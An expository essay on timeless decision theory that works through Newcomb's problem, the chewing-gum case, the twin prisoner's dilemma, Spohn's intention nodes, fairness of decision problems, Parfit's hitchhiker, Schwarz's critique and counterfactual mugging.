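To make the prediction transparent, Yudkowsky imagines an agent called Andy whose mind runs on a computer, so it can be copied exactly. The predictor copies Andy at 7 a.m. and runs the copy through the whole experiment, including a recorded announcement that the predictor has already filled or emptied box B. If the copy takes only box B, the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the real box B. At 8 a.m. the real Andy hears the same recording and chooses.

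In the physical part of the graph, arrows run from Andy's state at 7 a.m. to his choice at 8 and to the copy's choice, and from the copy's choice to the contents of box B. An observer who had examined Andy thoroughly at 7 a.m. might still not know what he would choose, but she would expect him and the copy to choose alike. The two choices therefore need a logical node as a common parent, for the same reason that the calculators' displays did.

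Andy conditions on what he knows, including his state at 7 a.m., and then intervenes on the logical node. If he sets it to "one box", the copy takes one box, box B is full, and Andy leaves with $1,000,000. If he sets it to "both boxes", the copy takes both, box B is empty, and he leaves with $1,000. He therefore takes one box. He reaches this answer because an arrow runs from the logical node to the copy's choice. A causal agent intervenes instead on the physical choice at 8 a.m., and no arrow leads from that choice to box B.

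If the predictor is fallible, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from the logical node to the prediction and attaches a probability to it. At 90% accuracy, the expected payoffs are $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing, the same as an evidential agent would calculate.

The tickle defence may cost an evidential agent the million, but a timeless agent can know her own inclinations without losing it. She takes them into account when she conditions on her starting state. If the predictor has reproduced her whole deliberation, the prediction still depends on the output of that deliberation, which she can intervene on. If the predictor detects only her first inclination and ignores what she does with it, the prediction depends on that inclination instead. The logical node then has no influence on box B, so a timeless agent takes both boxes.

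The agent's decision determines what is in the box without changing it. Yudkowsky discusses Martin Gardner's variant, in which box B is transparent and holds a large number written on a piece of paper. The agent wins the million if the number is prime, which she cannot check, and the predictor chose a prime if and only if it expected her to take one box. Gardner remarked that no act of will can turn a composite number into a prime. Yudkowsky agrees, but argues that no act of will can change the agent's decision either, since a fixed computation has only one output. Her decision can still determine which number the predictor wrote down. He wants decision theorists to speak of "determining" outcomes rather than "changing" them, and the theory is "timeless" in this sense.

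A causal theorist will ask why anyone should intervene on an abstract computation when the agent's body takes the boxes. Yudkowsky replies with the case of Bob, a causal theorist who has watched a thousand games in which the predictor was always right. When Bob sees another player take one box, he confidently expects it to hold a million dollars. When his own turn comes, he calculates that if he took one box he would get nothing. He has replaced a causal graph that correctly predicted a thousand games with one he would reject for any other player. If the predictor simulates him, he is also imagining a world in which one computation has two outputs, as if 678 × 987 could equal 669,186 in one place and 669,168 in another.

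Yudkowsky admits that the timeless agent also imagines the impossible. Her computation has only one output, so every option she rejects is logically impossible. His defence is that she does not yet know which options are impossible, whereas Bob could see the contradiction in what he imagines. This difference is real, but it would not trouble a causal theorist who thinks the supposition should be about the body. Yudkowsky himself gives the theorist's argument. If an outside force that the predictor did not foresee pressed the one-box button for Bob, he would get nothing, as he expected.

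The dispute is about choices that nobody makes, so watching one more game would not settle which supposition is right. Yudkowsky nevertheless argues that a causal agent can lose money on the choice she does make because of the probabilities she uses. Suppose the predictor has filled box B in 63 of the last 100 games, and she uses 63% as her probability that it is full. A third button lets her take both boxes and stake $100 on box B being full, with a return of $500 if she is right. She expects to gain 0.63 × $500 − $100 = $215 from the bet, so she presses the button. The predictor has foreseen that she would take both boxes, so box B is empty and she loses the $100. A causal agent can avoid the loss by forecasting her own choice first. She will then decline the bet but still take both boxes. The example therefore shows that she needs such a forecast, but it does not refute her theory.

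### Chewing gum

In the gum case, the physical graph has arrows from the gene CGTA to chewing and to throat abscesses, and from chewing to abscesses. Before adding logical nodes, Yudkowsky asks how the correlation between chewing and the gene could survive once people know about the correlation. If everyone followed causal decision theory, everyone who had read the research would chew, so chewing would no longer be evidence of the gene.

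He therefore invents a population in which the gene affects how people decide. People without the gene carry out an evidential computation, which he calls E, and avoid gum, while people with it carry out a different computation, X, and chew gum. E and X each have a logical node with an arrow to the individual's choice. The gene also has an arrow to the choice, because it determines which computation a person's brain carries out. But no arrow leads from the gene to E or X, because a gene can't change the output of a fixed computation, just as it can't change the product of two numbers.

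Suppose a man called Louie knows he is using computation X, the timeless procedure. When he conditions on this, he learns that he has the gene. He then intervenes on X. His risk of a fatal abscess is 89% if X outputs "chew" and 99% if it outputs "don't chew", so he chews. The probability that he has the gene is the same in both calculations, because the gene is not a descendant of X. If people with and without the gene used X, he would be less sure whether he had it, but the probability would still be the same for both options. He would make the same calculation as a causal agent, and would still chew.

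The arrows out of the logical node account for the difference between the two problems:

| | Newcomb's problem | Chewing gum |
|---|---|---|
| What is settled before the choice | The contents of box B | The agent's genes |
| Does an arrow path lead to it from the logical node? | Yes, through the prediction | No |
| What the intervention alters | The act, the prediction and the contents of box B | The act and the risk of an abscess |
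| What a timeless agent does | Takes one box | Chews |

In a graph with only physical nodes, the two problems have the same structure, as Gibbard and Harper argued. Adding the logical nodes lets a single rule give the two answers Yudkowsky wanted.

Under Louie's graph, a friend who sees him chewing gum should still infer that he probably has the gene, and Louie would infer the same about someone else. An evidential agent also uses this inference to make her own choice. She thinks that if she avoided gum, she would probably turn out not to have the gene. But if X's output were to avoid gum, every carrier using X would avoid it, and avoiding gum would no longer be a sign of healthy genes. Yudkowsky finds the same mistake here as in Bob's reasoning, because the evidential agent imagines her own decision changing while the same computation in everyone else still gives the old answer.

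His population is far-fetched, but he presents it as only one way the gene might work, and the result does not depend on it. If the gene acts by giving people a craving for gum, the craving is part of the agent's starting state, and she conditions on it before she intervenes. The evidential theorist's tickle defence relied on the same observation. But the timeless agent gets the right answer even if she does not notice the craving, because her intervention does not change the probability of the gene. For the same reason, she eats the vanilla ice cream in Newcomb's Soda, where her decision does not affect which soda the experimenters gave her.

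### The prisoner's dilemma

Two players sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Each chooses once whether to cooperate or defect, and each cares only about her own payoff. Altair writes the four payoffs as u₁ to u₄, from worst to best, and suggests reading the subscripts as the payoffs themselves. In the table, the agent's payoff comes first:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
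| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Agent defects | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A causal agent cuts the arrows into her own act, so the probability c that her opponent cooperates is the same whatever she does. Her expected payoffs are:

EU(cooperate) = 3c + 1(1 − c) = 1 + 2c

EU(defect) = 4c + 2(1 − c) = 2 + 2c

Defecting is worth exactly 1 more than cooperating for every value of c, so a causal agent always defects, even if she knows her opponent is a perfect copy of her. Two causal agents get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had cooperated.

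A timeless agent's graph has a logical node for her decision computation, with an arrow to her own act and possibly one to her opponent's. Suppose that with probability r he is running the same computation, so that he cooperates if and only if she does. Otherwise he acts independently and cooperates with probability c. Then:

EU(cooperate) = 3r + (1 − r)(1 + 2c)

EU(defect) = 2r + (1 − r)(2 + 2c)

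Subtracting the second from the first gives r − (1 − r) = 2r − 1, so cooperating is better exactly when r is greater than 1/2, whatever the value of c. For example, if r is 0.9 and c is 0.5, cooperating is worth 2.9 and defecting 2.1. If r is 0.2 and c is still 0.5, cooperating is worth 2.2 and defecting 2.8, so she defects.

The threshold of one half depends on these payoffs. By cooperating, she gains u₃ − u₂ if her opponent runs the same computation. If he does not, she loses u₄ − u₃ when he cooperates and u₂ − u₁ when he defects. All three differences are 1 here. If the payoffs were 0, 1, 5 and 6, mutual cooperation would give her 4 more than mutual defection, and she would cooperate whenever r exceeded 1/5. When the two possible losses differ, the threshold also depends on c. With payoffs of 0, 1, 3 and 5, it is 1/3 if an independent opponent is sure to defect and 1/2 if he is sure to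 cooperate.

Altair works with the probability that the opponent cooperates given each of the agent's choices, rather than with r. He concludes that a timeless agent cooperates if she thinks her opponent is very likely to cooperate if she cooperates and very likely to defect if she defects. Both conditions matter, because the chance that the opponent cooperates if she does is r + (1 − r)c, which can be high merely because he is likely to cooperate whatever she does. Her choice should depend on how much that chance would fall if she defected, which is exactly r. Against someone who always cooperates, r is zero, so a timeless agent defects and collects 4.

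Her cooperation is therefore a precise version of Hofstadter's superrationality, not a form of kindness. It also shows when superrationality does not apply.

An evidential agent would cooperate on the same terms if a shared computation were the only source of the correlation. The two theories give different answers when the correlation has another source. Suppose a gene disposes people to cooperate, and the organisers always pair people who share it. The two players do not run the same computation. An evidential agent who cannot detect the gene's influence might cooperate, because cooperating would be good news about her opponent's genes. A timeless agent would defect, for the same reason she chews gum.

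Researchers have reached similar results with programs that read each other's source code before they play. As Altair recounts, Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that a program which cooperates if and only if its opponent has identical code will cooperate with a copy of itself. Vladimir Slepnev's 2010 program cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Given enough time to search for proofs, two such programs cooperate even if their code differs. But Slepnev's program also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, while a timeless agent would defect and gain an extra point. Altair therefore does not count it as an implementation of the theory, and when he wrote, nobody had settled whether one was possible in this setting.

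### Spohn's intention nodes

In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn (2012) gives a different causal argument for taking one box. He represents the agent's decision as a node separate from the act that carries it out. A decision here is a state of mind, made up of beliefs and desires, that ends in an intention. He calls a graph with such nodes a "reflexive decision graph" because the agent who uses it reflects on the causes of her own actions.

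Spohn introduces the idea with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers someone $10,000 if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make her ill for a few hours but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check her intention at midnight, and the reward does not depend on whether she drinks. By noon she will have no reason to drink, and if she foresees this, it is hard to see how she can sincerely intend to. Spohn answers that before midnight she should decide to drink. Her decision then causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking, and it is a good decision because $10,000 is worth a few hours of illness. In Spohn's usage, being decided includes refusing to reconsider, so she drinks at noon.

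Spohn treats Newcomb's problem in the same way. Ellery Eells had drawn a graph in which some unknown factor influences both the prediction and the agent's intention. In that graph, an agent who is aware of her intention takes both boxes, as in the tickle defence. Spohn proposes instead that the decision is the common cause, with one arrow to the act and another to the prediction. On this view, deciding to take one box causes the predictor to fill box B, in the ordinary sense of "cause", so a causal agent should decide to take one box.

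Someone who removes the decision node to simplify the graph has to replace the node with an arrow from the act to the earlier prediction. Spohn explains that this arrow is only what remains of the common cause, not backward causation, and he derives rules for when a simplified graph may contain such an arrow. A causal agent who uses the simplified graph also takes one box.

Like timeless decision theory, Spohn's theory does not advise people to avoid harmless pleasures. In the smoking version of the gum case, an agent who desires to smoke should do so, because her decision does not affect the gene. But if the desire itself caused cancer by some route other than smoking, Spohn argues, a rational agent would not have the desire and would not smoke.

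The theories differ mainly in that Spohn's decision node stands for an event in one person's mind at a particular time, so the decision must come before the prediction to influence it. But in the usual story the agent hears about the boxes only after the predictor has left. Spohn suggests that she may have been committed to taking one box all along, simply by being rational, and that the predictor noticed. He compares this to believing that there are no polar bears in Africa without ever having considered the question. He accepts that this "may be the weak part" of his account. A timeless agent need not have decided in advance, because a logical node has no date and the predictor need only have worked out what her computation would output. Spohn's theory has the advantage that all its nodes stand for ordinary events, so he needs no method for deciding where a computation occurs.

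Altair reports that Spohn's theory, as he presents it in a 2003 paper, fails to achieve mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, even though Spohn wrote the paper partly to justify cooperation in the one-shot game. Altair's only explanation is that intention nodes do not quite capture the same concept as logical nodes, but the graphs suggest why the theory fails. A player's intention can influence a predictor who has been observing her, but not a stranger in another room who knows nothing about her, even if he reasons exactly as she does. A timeless agent can take the stranger's reasoning into account because her decision node is a parent of both players' acts, whereas her intention causes only her own.

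## Which problems are a fair test, and on which of them the theory is optimal

### The Alphabetical Box

A timeless agent usually gets a million dollars in Newcomb's problem, while a causal agent usually gets a thousand. This counts in favour of the timeless rule only if Newcomb's problem is a fair test, because anyone can invent a problem on which a bad rule does well. *Timeless Decision Theory* contains one called the Alphabetical Box. An agent chooses between boxes A and B, and a predictor has put a million dollars in box A if and only if it expected her to choose by alphabetical order. If she takes box A because she has calculated that it is probably worth more, rather than because it comes first alphabetically, she will probably find it empty.

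In a grimmer version, box A holds $1,000, box B holds $2,000, and a superintelligence reads the agent's thoughts. It will kill her three-year-old daughter unless she picks a box by alphabetical order, without weighing the consequences. An agent who could edit her own decision procedure would add an exception for that one hour, and she would be right to do so. The rule "maximise expected utility" is therefore reflectively inconsistent on this problem. Yudkowsky does not conclude that rational people choose alphabetically, because the superintelligence rewards the method regardless of which box it selects, so the reward is not evidence that the method leads to good choices.

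He calls a problem fair if doing worse than others on it reflects badly on an agent's rationality. He also requires that the agent do worse systematically and foresee it, which rules out bad luck. The chewing-gum case shows that these conditions are not sufficient. A woman with the gene CGTA who chews gum can expect to die younger than people without the gene who avoid gum. But they would outlive her whatever anyone chose, so she has reason to wish for different genes, not for a different decision rule.

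### What the payoffs may depend on

Yudkowsky judges whether a problem is fair by its mechanism, the procedure that determines what each agent receives. This procedure may use coin tosses or facts about the outside world, but the problem's fairness depends on which facts about the agent the mechanism uses.

A problem is action-determined if its mechanism uses no fact about the agent except acts she has already performed. It is decision-determined if its mechanism uses no fact about her except what she chooses in decisions she definitely faces at some point, whether or not she has made them yet. Every action-determined problem is also decision-determined, since an act she has performed is also what she chose. Newcomb's problem is decision-determined but not action-determined, because its mechanism uses her choice both when she collects her boxes and earlier, when the predictor fills box B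 before she has acted.

Under either definition, her payoff doesn't depend on how she arrived at her choice. Ordinary payoff tables already reflect this, because their rows list acts and not theories. Yudkowsky imagines the outrage if someone defended a theory Q with a table in which its followers received $1,000,000 and causal theorists received $1,000.

Nozick's original version of Newcomb's problem fails this standard. He specified in a footnote that the predictor leaves box B empty if it expects the agent to decide by tossing a coin. An agent who takes only box B because of a coin toss finds it empty, while one who reasons her way to the same choice finds a million dollars. Yudkowsky drops this rule and assumes that the predictor, though it may make mistakes, is equally reliable however the agent decides.

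A record of past payoffs cannot show that a problem is decision-determined. Suppose vaccine B makes people with one genotype ill for a month and people with another ill for only a day, but by coincidence only people with the first genotype have ever taken it. Everyone who has taken vaccine A was ill for a week. Judging by this record, the choice of vaccine alone seems to determine how long someone is ill, yet a person with the second genotype who knows all this would be foolish to take A. Yudkowsky therefore defines the classes of problems by the mechanism and not by the record.

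He classifies Newcomb's problem, the gum case and the Alphabetical Box himself. The other rows apply his definitions to problems from earlier sections.

| Problem | Facts about the agent that the mechanism uses | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, without the coin rule | Her choice, before and after she makes it | Decision-determined, not action-determined |
| The sale of two boxes to a causal agent | Her choice, before and after she makes it | Decision-determined, not action-determined |
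| Prisoner's dilemma, each player against her own copy | Her choice, which is also the copy's | Decision-determined, not action-determined |
| Newcomb's Soda | Her choice of ice cream, once made | Action-determined |
| Chewing gum | Whether she chews, and her genes | Neither |
| Newcomb's problem with a predictor that uses education or height | Her choice, once made, and those traits | Neither |
| The Alphabetical Box | Her method of choosing | Neither |

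The gum case belongs to neither class, but it is not a counterexample to timeless decision theory, because chewing is the better choice with or without the gene.

### Decisions the agent definitely faces

The words "definitely faces" exclude many problems. Without them, an agent's payoff could depend on what it would choose in any situation. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a mind reader who gives $1,000,000 to anyone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The payment depends only on what people would choose, not on how they reason, but they may never face that choice. Someone could penalise any decision theory this way, by finding a choice it makes in one problem and, in another, fining agents who would make that choice. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that no decision theory is safe from this.

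With the restriction in place, a decision-determined problem uses no more information about the agent than an action-determined one. In both, her payoff depends only on the choices she makes and on chance. The only difference is that a decision-determined mechanism may use a choice before she makes it.

The restriction also excludes some problems that do not look rigged. In counterfactual mugging, for example, a predictor may reward an agent for a payment she would have made if a coin had landed the other way. The arguments below do not apply to such problems.

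### Causal agents and Gloria

Yudkowsky argues that causal decision theory is optimal on action-determined problems. In these problems, the kind of agent someone is affects her payoff only through what she does, and a causal agent accounts for all the effects of her acts. So no other agent can systematically do better, and a causal agent has no reason to pay for a commitment or to avoid information.

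To show what goes wrong elsewhere, he describes a causal agent called Randy, who may press one of two buttons. The brown button pays $1,000 and the orange one pays $10,000, so Randy presses orange. Now suppose that pressing orange also cancels a $1,000,000 deposit that would have reached his account on Wednesday. If Randy considers this, he presses brown. But if he knows about the deposit and for some reason cannot let it influence his deliberation, he presses orange and ends up $991,000 worse off.

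Yudkowsky thinks a causal agent in Newcomb's problem makes the same kind of mistake. She knows that the contents of box B depend on what sort of choice she makes, but she leaves this out of her calculation. He says she lacks "determinative symmetry", which an agent has if everything she believes depends on her choice also helps to determine that choice.

He then constructs an agent, Gloria, who has this property on every decision-determined problem. Gloria knows the mechanism. For each choice d open to her, she works out the probabilities of the outcomes o that the mechanism gives to agents who choose d, and calculates:

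EU(d) = Σ U(o) × P(o for agents who choose d), summed over all outcomes o

She picks the d with the highest total. If the problem contains several decisions, d is a list with one choice for each.

On a decision-determined problem, no agent can expect more utility than Gloria, as Gloria measures it. The probabilities in the formula are the same for every agent who chooses d, however she reasons, and Gloria already chooses the best d. A rival can do better on a given day only by luck. Gloria also never wishes for another decision rule, because a different rule could benefit her only by making a better choice than the one she already makes.

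Most of this follows from the definition of a decision-determined problem, so Gloria's optimality is not a deep result. But it does show that an agent can take one box without being confused about causes. Yudkowsky has Randy shout to Gloria that she would be $1,000 richer if she took both boxes. When she ignores him, he concludes that she must believe her hand can fill box B. She need not believe this, since she could be a short computer program that reads a description of the problem and prints the best choice.

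Gloria gives no answer to problems outside her class, or to those whose mechanisms she does not fully know. Yudkowsky wanted a general theory that agrees with her wherever she has an answer. He claims that a timeless agent makes the same choice as Gloria on any decision-determined problem the agent fully understands, and the same choice as a causal agent on action-determined problems. The graph suggests why. Arrows run from the logical node to the agent's act and to every prediction of it, so intervening on the node changes everything that the mechanism derives from the agent's choice.

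This claim is not a theorem, because it concerns a procedure that Yudkowsky describes only in words. Gloria starts with the right probabilities for every choice, while a timeless agent has to draw a graph and calculate them from it. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, an article on an explanatory website sympathetic to the theory, expresses doubt that such graphs can represent anything more complicated than one exact algorithm running in two places. If they cannot, a timeless agent may do worse than Gloria when a predictor reasons about the agent without copying it.

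### Why a causal agent would rewrite herself

Reena is a causal agent who can make resolutions and always keeps them. If she hears about a particular Newcomb's problem before the predictor examines her, she resolves to take only box B, like the causal agent who signed the notary's contract. If she learns only that some decision-determined problem is coming, she cannot settle on a particular act, but she can still resolve to do whatever Gloria would do.

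She may also fear landing in such a problem without warning. She then resolves to do what Gloria would do in every decision-determined problem she meets. She already makes Gloria's choices on action-determined problems, so this resolution turns her into a copy of Gloria.

Her reasoning is causal throughout, because a resolution made before a prediction also affects the prediction. Once the predictor has left, it seems to her that changing the rule can no longer help.

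Reena therefore has a reason to imitate Gloria only where the prediction comes after her rewrite, which is a weaker result than the one Yudkowsky states. Yudkowsky and Soares note that a causal agent who modifies herself would drop causal decision theory for future problems but keep it for any Newcomblike problem already under way. If a predictor scanned Reena before the rewrite, she still plans to take both of its boxes.

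An agent could avoid even this much by valuing causal reasoning for its own sake. Yudkowsky mentions that Isaac Asimov said he would take only box A. Someone proud enough of her principles might refuse any sum to change them. She would be reflectively consistent, but only because she cares more about her rule than about its results. The argument about Reena applies to agents who value a rule for its results.

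### Parfit's hitchhiker

A causal theorist may object that people deliberate to find acts with good effects. A predictor who responds to the deliberation itself, before any act, might seem as arbitrary as a billionaire who pays people to believe the sky is green. In reply, Yudkowsky uses a story by the philosopher Derek Parfit. A traveller's car breaks down in the desert at midnight. The only other driver for miles could take her home, and she promises to reward him when they arrive. She cares only about herself and cannot lie convincingly.

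In Yudkowsky's version, the rescue costs the driver $20 in food and petrol and the reward is $100. The driver is as selfish as she is, so he expects to gain from rescuing her if he thinks there is more than a 20% chance that she will pay. Once home, a causal traveller would see no benefit in paying and would keep her money. An evidential traveller would do the same, because she would already know that she was safe, so keeping the money would not be bad news about her rescue. The driver can tell from their faces what they would do, so he leaves both in the desert.

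In Arbital's analysis, a traveller who follows timeless decision theory pays the driver. Her graph has a logical node for what she decides on reaching the city, with an arrow to the driver's forecast and another from the forecast to her rescue. When she sets the node to "refuse" and recomputes everything downstream, she finds that she would have died. To do this, she considers a world in which she is not in the city, although she can see that she is.

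The driver has no grudge against rational people. Yudkowsky suggests that he could think of travellers as black boxes, some of which produce $100 when he moves them out of the desert. He wants to pick up only those. People try to predict each other for ordinary selfish reasons like his, and they treat each other based on what they predict.

The argument holds even if the driver reads faces imperfectly, as real drivers do. Yudkowsky imagines that the driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist who spent decades studying tiny movements of the face. He argues that even a dependence of 0.0001 on the agent's disposition makes the causal calculation of expected utility slightly wrong. Such a small error would often leave the choice unchanged, but it matters when the stakes are high. Suppose that rescue is worth $1,000,000 to the traveller, as Yudkowsky and Soares assume, and that being someone who would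 pay raises her chance of rescue by 0.0001. The increase is worth 0.0001 × $1,000,000 = $100. The disposition costs her $100 only if she reaches the city, so even this small increase is enough to cover the expected cost.

A causal traveller might still pay to protect her reputation. If drivers judge people only by what they have done before, the problem is action-determined, and she can count future rescues as an effect of paying now. But she loses this reason to pay if drivers judge her by more than her record. Yudkowsky considers a Newcomb's problem that lasts for exactly five rounds. The causal agent will take both boxes in the fifth round, because no rounds follow, and the predictor can work this out. Taking one box in the fourth round therefore gains her nothing in the fifth, so she takes both boxes in the fourth round too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round.

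Yudkowsky concedes that the hitchhiker's problem is not purely decision-determined. Some people blush more easily than others, and a traveller who sincerely but wrongly believed that she would pay might get a free ride. He calls the problem "decision-contaminated", meaning that the payoffs depend on her choice and on other facts about her. The problem also conflicts with the restriction to decisions she definitely faces, because a traveller who would refuse to pay never reaches the city, so the driver responds to a decision that she never has to make. The proof that Gloria is optimal therefore does not strictly cover the hitchhiker's problem, though the story is good evidence that predicted choices affect payoffs in ordinary life.

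### "Why aren't you rich?"

Gibbard and Harper knew the objection that causal agents end up poorer. They concluded that if a good predictor rewards predicted irrationality, then "irrationality will be richly rewarded". They also thought the objection proved too much, because by the same reasoning, some people who had already received the million should leave behind $1,000 that they could see.

Yudkowsky replies by describing a predictor that really is prejudiced. It examines each agent and leaves box B empty if she follows theory Q, whatever she is going to choose. Followers of Q do badly, but they take both boxes like everyone else, because their choice can't change what is in box B. The predictor in Newcomb's problem, by contrast, considers only the choice. Someone who left box A behind because she disliked its colour would find a million dollars in box B if the predictor foresaw her choice.

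Yudkowsky and Soares add that anyone who says the predictor rewards irrationality needs separate evidence that one-boxers are irrational. Choosing alphabetically gives bad results almost everywhere else, which is such evidence against it. The medical cases are also some evidence against evidential decision theory. But a timeless agent chews the gum, so a critic cannot use that case against her. Citing her choice in Newcomb's problem as the evidence would assume what the critic has to prove.

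James Joyce gave the causal theorist's answer in a dialogue, quoted by Yudkowsky, in which a psychologist is the predictor. Irene refuses the $1,000 and gets the million, while Rachel gets only the $1,000. When Irene asks whether Rachel wishes she were more like Irene, Rachel admits that she does, since she would then have had the million. But Rachel envies Irene's options without approving of her choice. She says she took the $1,000 because it was the most that someone like her could get.

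This is a consistent position, and it shows that wishing to be a certain kind of person does not commit someone to acting like that person. Yudkowsky answers that Rachel's wish is as general as it could be. She wishes only to be someone who refuses the $1,000, and does not want Irene's genes or reasons in particular. The woman with CGTA also envies other people, but becoming a person who avoids gum would not help her. Rachel could accept this difference and still maintain that when she chose, it was too late to become someone who refuses the money.

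Causal theorists can also point to cases in which the evidential agent ends up poorer. Arbital describes a man known for his honesty and his skill at predicting people. He writes to the owner of an apartment building to ask for $1,000. He tells her that either her building has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000, or he has predicted that she will pay, but not both. An evidential owner reasons that if she pays, her building is probably free of termites, so she pays. A causal owner keeps her money because paying does not kill termites. A timeless owner also keeps hers, because there is no arrow from her decision to the termites.

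Suppose that 1% of buildings have termites, that the man never errs, and that he sends the letter whenever it is true. Owners who would pay receive it only when they have no termites. On average they lose:

0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990

Owners who would refuse to pay receive the letter only when they have termites, so they lose 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000 on average. Owners who would pay lose $990 more on average. But among owners who receive the letter, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000. An evidential theorist who looked only at these owners could argue that paying leaves people richer. Which owners do better therefore depends on which groups we compare.

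### Schwarz's critique

Much of Schwarz's criticism in *On Functional Decision Theory* concerns this choice of comparison. Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, criticizes their functional theory, but his doubts about judging theories by wealth also apply to the timeless theory.

Schwarz's main example is blackmail. Someone has done something that would ruin her if it became public, and she can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1. A functional agent refuses, because people who would refuse seldom receive such demands. Schwarz finds this insane, because she has already received the demand and can no longer avoid it.

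In a version of the case in Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, the blackmailer demands $1,000, and exposure would cost the victim $1,000,000. People who would pay always receive the demand and lose $1,000. The blackmailer mistakes a refuser for a payer with probability 0.0009, so refusers lose an average of 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900, which makes them $100 better off on average. But a refuser who receives the demand loses $999,000 more than a payer would. Schwarz accepts that the average is the right figure for an engineer designing an agent for a whole lifetime, but he denies that it settles what someone who has already received the demand should do.

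He adds that even the engineer's answer depends on the environment. If somebody set out to punish functional agents, it would be unwise to build one. Yudkowsky and Soares would call such an environment unfair for the same reason that the Alphabetical Box is unfair.

The engineer could also change what the agent wants. In Schwarz's version of the prisoner's dilemma with a twin, each prisoner serves five years if both confess and one year if neither does. If only one confesses, she goes free and her twin serves ten years. Suppose one twin cares equally about both sentences. If the other stays silent, the total is two years if she stays silent too and ten if she confesses. If the other confesses, the total is ten either way. Silence is never worse and sometimes better, so even a causal agent can choose it. Similarly, a proud causal agent might refuse blackmail out of spite. Schwarz would build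 a causal agent who cares about others. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such situations almost never arise.

Schwarz's proposal to change the agent's aims is a serious alternative if the goal is to explain why people keep promises and resist threats. A hitchhiker who follows causal decision theory and values keeping her word at more than $100 would pay the driver and get her ride. But the proposal does not help an agent pursue the aims she already has, which is what a decision theory is supposed to do.

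In another of his cases, someone is deciding whether to have children. She knows they would make her miserable, but she would rather be miserable than never have existed. Her father probably faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If people who followed the theory chose not to have children, she would probably not exist. So if she follows functional decision theory, she has children and is miserable, whereas someone who follows causal decision theory has none and lives happily.

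The case is less damaging than it looks, because the two daughters face different problems. If the father followed the functional theory, his choice matches the reasoning of a functional daughter but not that of a causal one. A causal daughter can therefore decide against children without this implying anything about her own existence. The payoffs depend on how the daughter reasons, so the problem is not decision-determined. A fair comparison would give each daughter a father who reasons as she does, and most of those who would refuse to have children would then never be born. Schwarz would probably not accept this reply, since he doubts that this kind of fairness is the right standard.

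In a reply to a reader, he proposes a different test that compares how well the theories do across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about. He says selfish causal agents generally do better on this test because it ignores how an agent's disposition affects which problems she meets. He acknowledges that he cannot prove his test is better.

Schwarz makes the same point about Yudkowsky and Soares, who call a problem fair if the outcome depends only on what the agent does in it. He asks what "depends" means. If it means that the agent's act is evidence about the outcome, evidential agents will often do best. Causal theorists will say that Newcomb's problem is unfair because the outcome also depends on what is already in box B, which the agent cannot control. He thinks the functional theory does best only on a special reading of "depends" designed to suit it.

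Yudkowsky's definition of a decision-determined problem is more precise than the phrase Schwarz attacks, because it specifies which facts the mechanism may use. But it does not show that this class is the right test of rationality, rather than the narrower class of action-determined problems. A causal theorist can accept both definitions and still insist that the only fair way to judge an agent is by what she has already done.

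### What would settle the dispute

Yudkowsky and Soares would like a formal criterion that separates fair problems from unfair ones, so they can compare theories systematically. They do not yet know whether their theory is optimal, or even how to define optimality formally. In one of their examples, somebody has a copy of Fiona, a functional agent, and fines anyone who does the same as the copy. Fiona always pays the fine, while Carl, a causal agent, may escape it. This seems unfair to Fiona, even though nobody checks how she reasons. It would be fairer to test Carl against a copy of himself, but they know of no general way to translate a problem for one agent into the equivalent problem for another. The example is also awkward for Yudkowsky's definition, because what the copy does can count as a fact about the outside world.

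Even a good formal criterion would not settle whether one-boxing is rational unless both sides accepted it. Yudkowsky observes that two people can agree that causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, and that a causal agent who thought ahead would adopt a rule of taking only one, yet still choose differently when they face the boxes themselves. They agree on how much each kind of agent can expect to receive.

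Decision theorists disagree about whether a correct theory of rational choice must endorse its own use. Yudkowsky and Soares think it must, and ask whether it would make sense to hide decision theory textbooks from one's children in case they adopted the correct theory and did worse. They report that some causal theorists, including Joyce, accept that a rational agent may want to change her decision rule. Another problem in which agents following one theory end up richer would do less to settle the disagreement than an argument, for or against the requirement that a theory endorse its own use, that doesn't assume one of the theories.

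The claim that a timeless agent matches Gloria is easier to test. A single decision-determined problem would refute it if the timeless agent fully understood the mechanism and still expected less than some other agent. To prove it, someone would first have to formalize the timeless procedure, including the step in which the agent draws her graph.

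## Why a timeless agent would change its own decision rule

### Counterfactual mugging

Gloria's optimality, and the claim that the timeless agent matches her, hold only where the payoffs depend on decisions the agent definitely faces. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) presents a problem without this restriction. A predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid the $100 on tails. The predictor is honest, and the agent knows the rules. The coin has landed tails, and the predictor asks for the $100.

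Nesov rules out the easy reasons for paying. The deal happens only once, so she cannot be building a reputation. She had not heard of the game before the toss, so she could not have signed a contract. The coin is deterministic and lands the same way in practically every branch of a quantum "many-worlds" universe, so she cannot justify paying by assuming that a copy of her elsewhere is collecting the $10,000.

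Before the toss, the two ways of responding to tails have these expected values:

EU(pay on tails) = 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

EU(refuse on tails) = $0

A timeless agent's graph has a logical node for her answer to the request, with arrows to her act and to the prediction. The prediction and the coin determine whether she gets the $10,000. After seeing the coin land tails, she conditions on that result and then intervenes on the node. If she sets it to "pay", the predictor foresees that she pays, but she can't get the $10,000 on tails whatever the prediction, so she loses $100. If she sets it to "refuse", she loses nothing, so she refuses.

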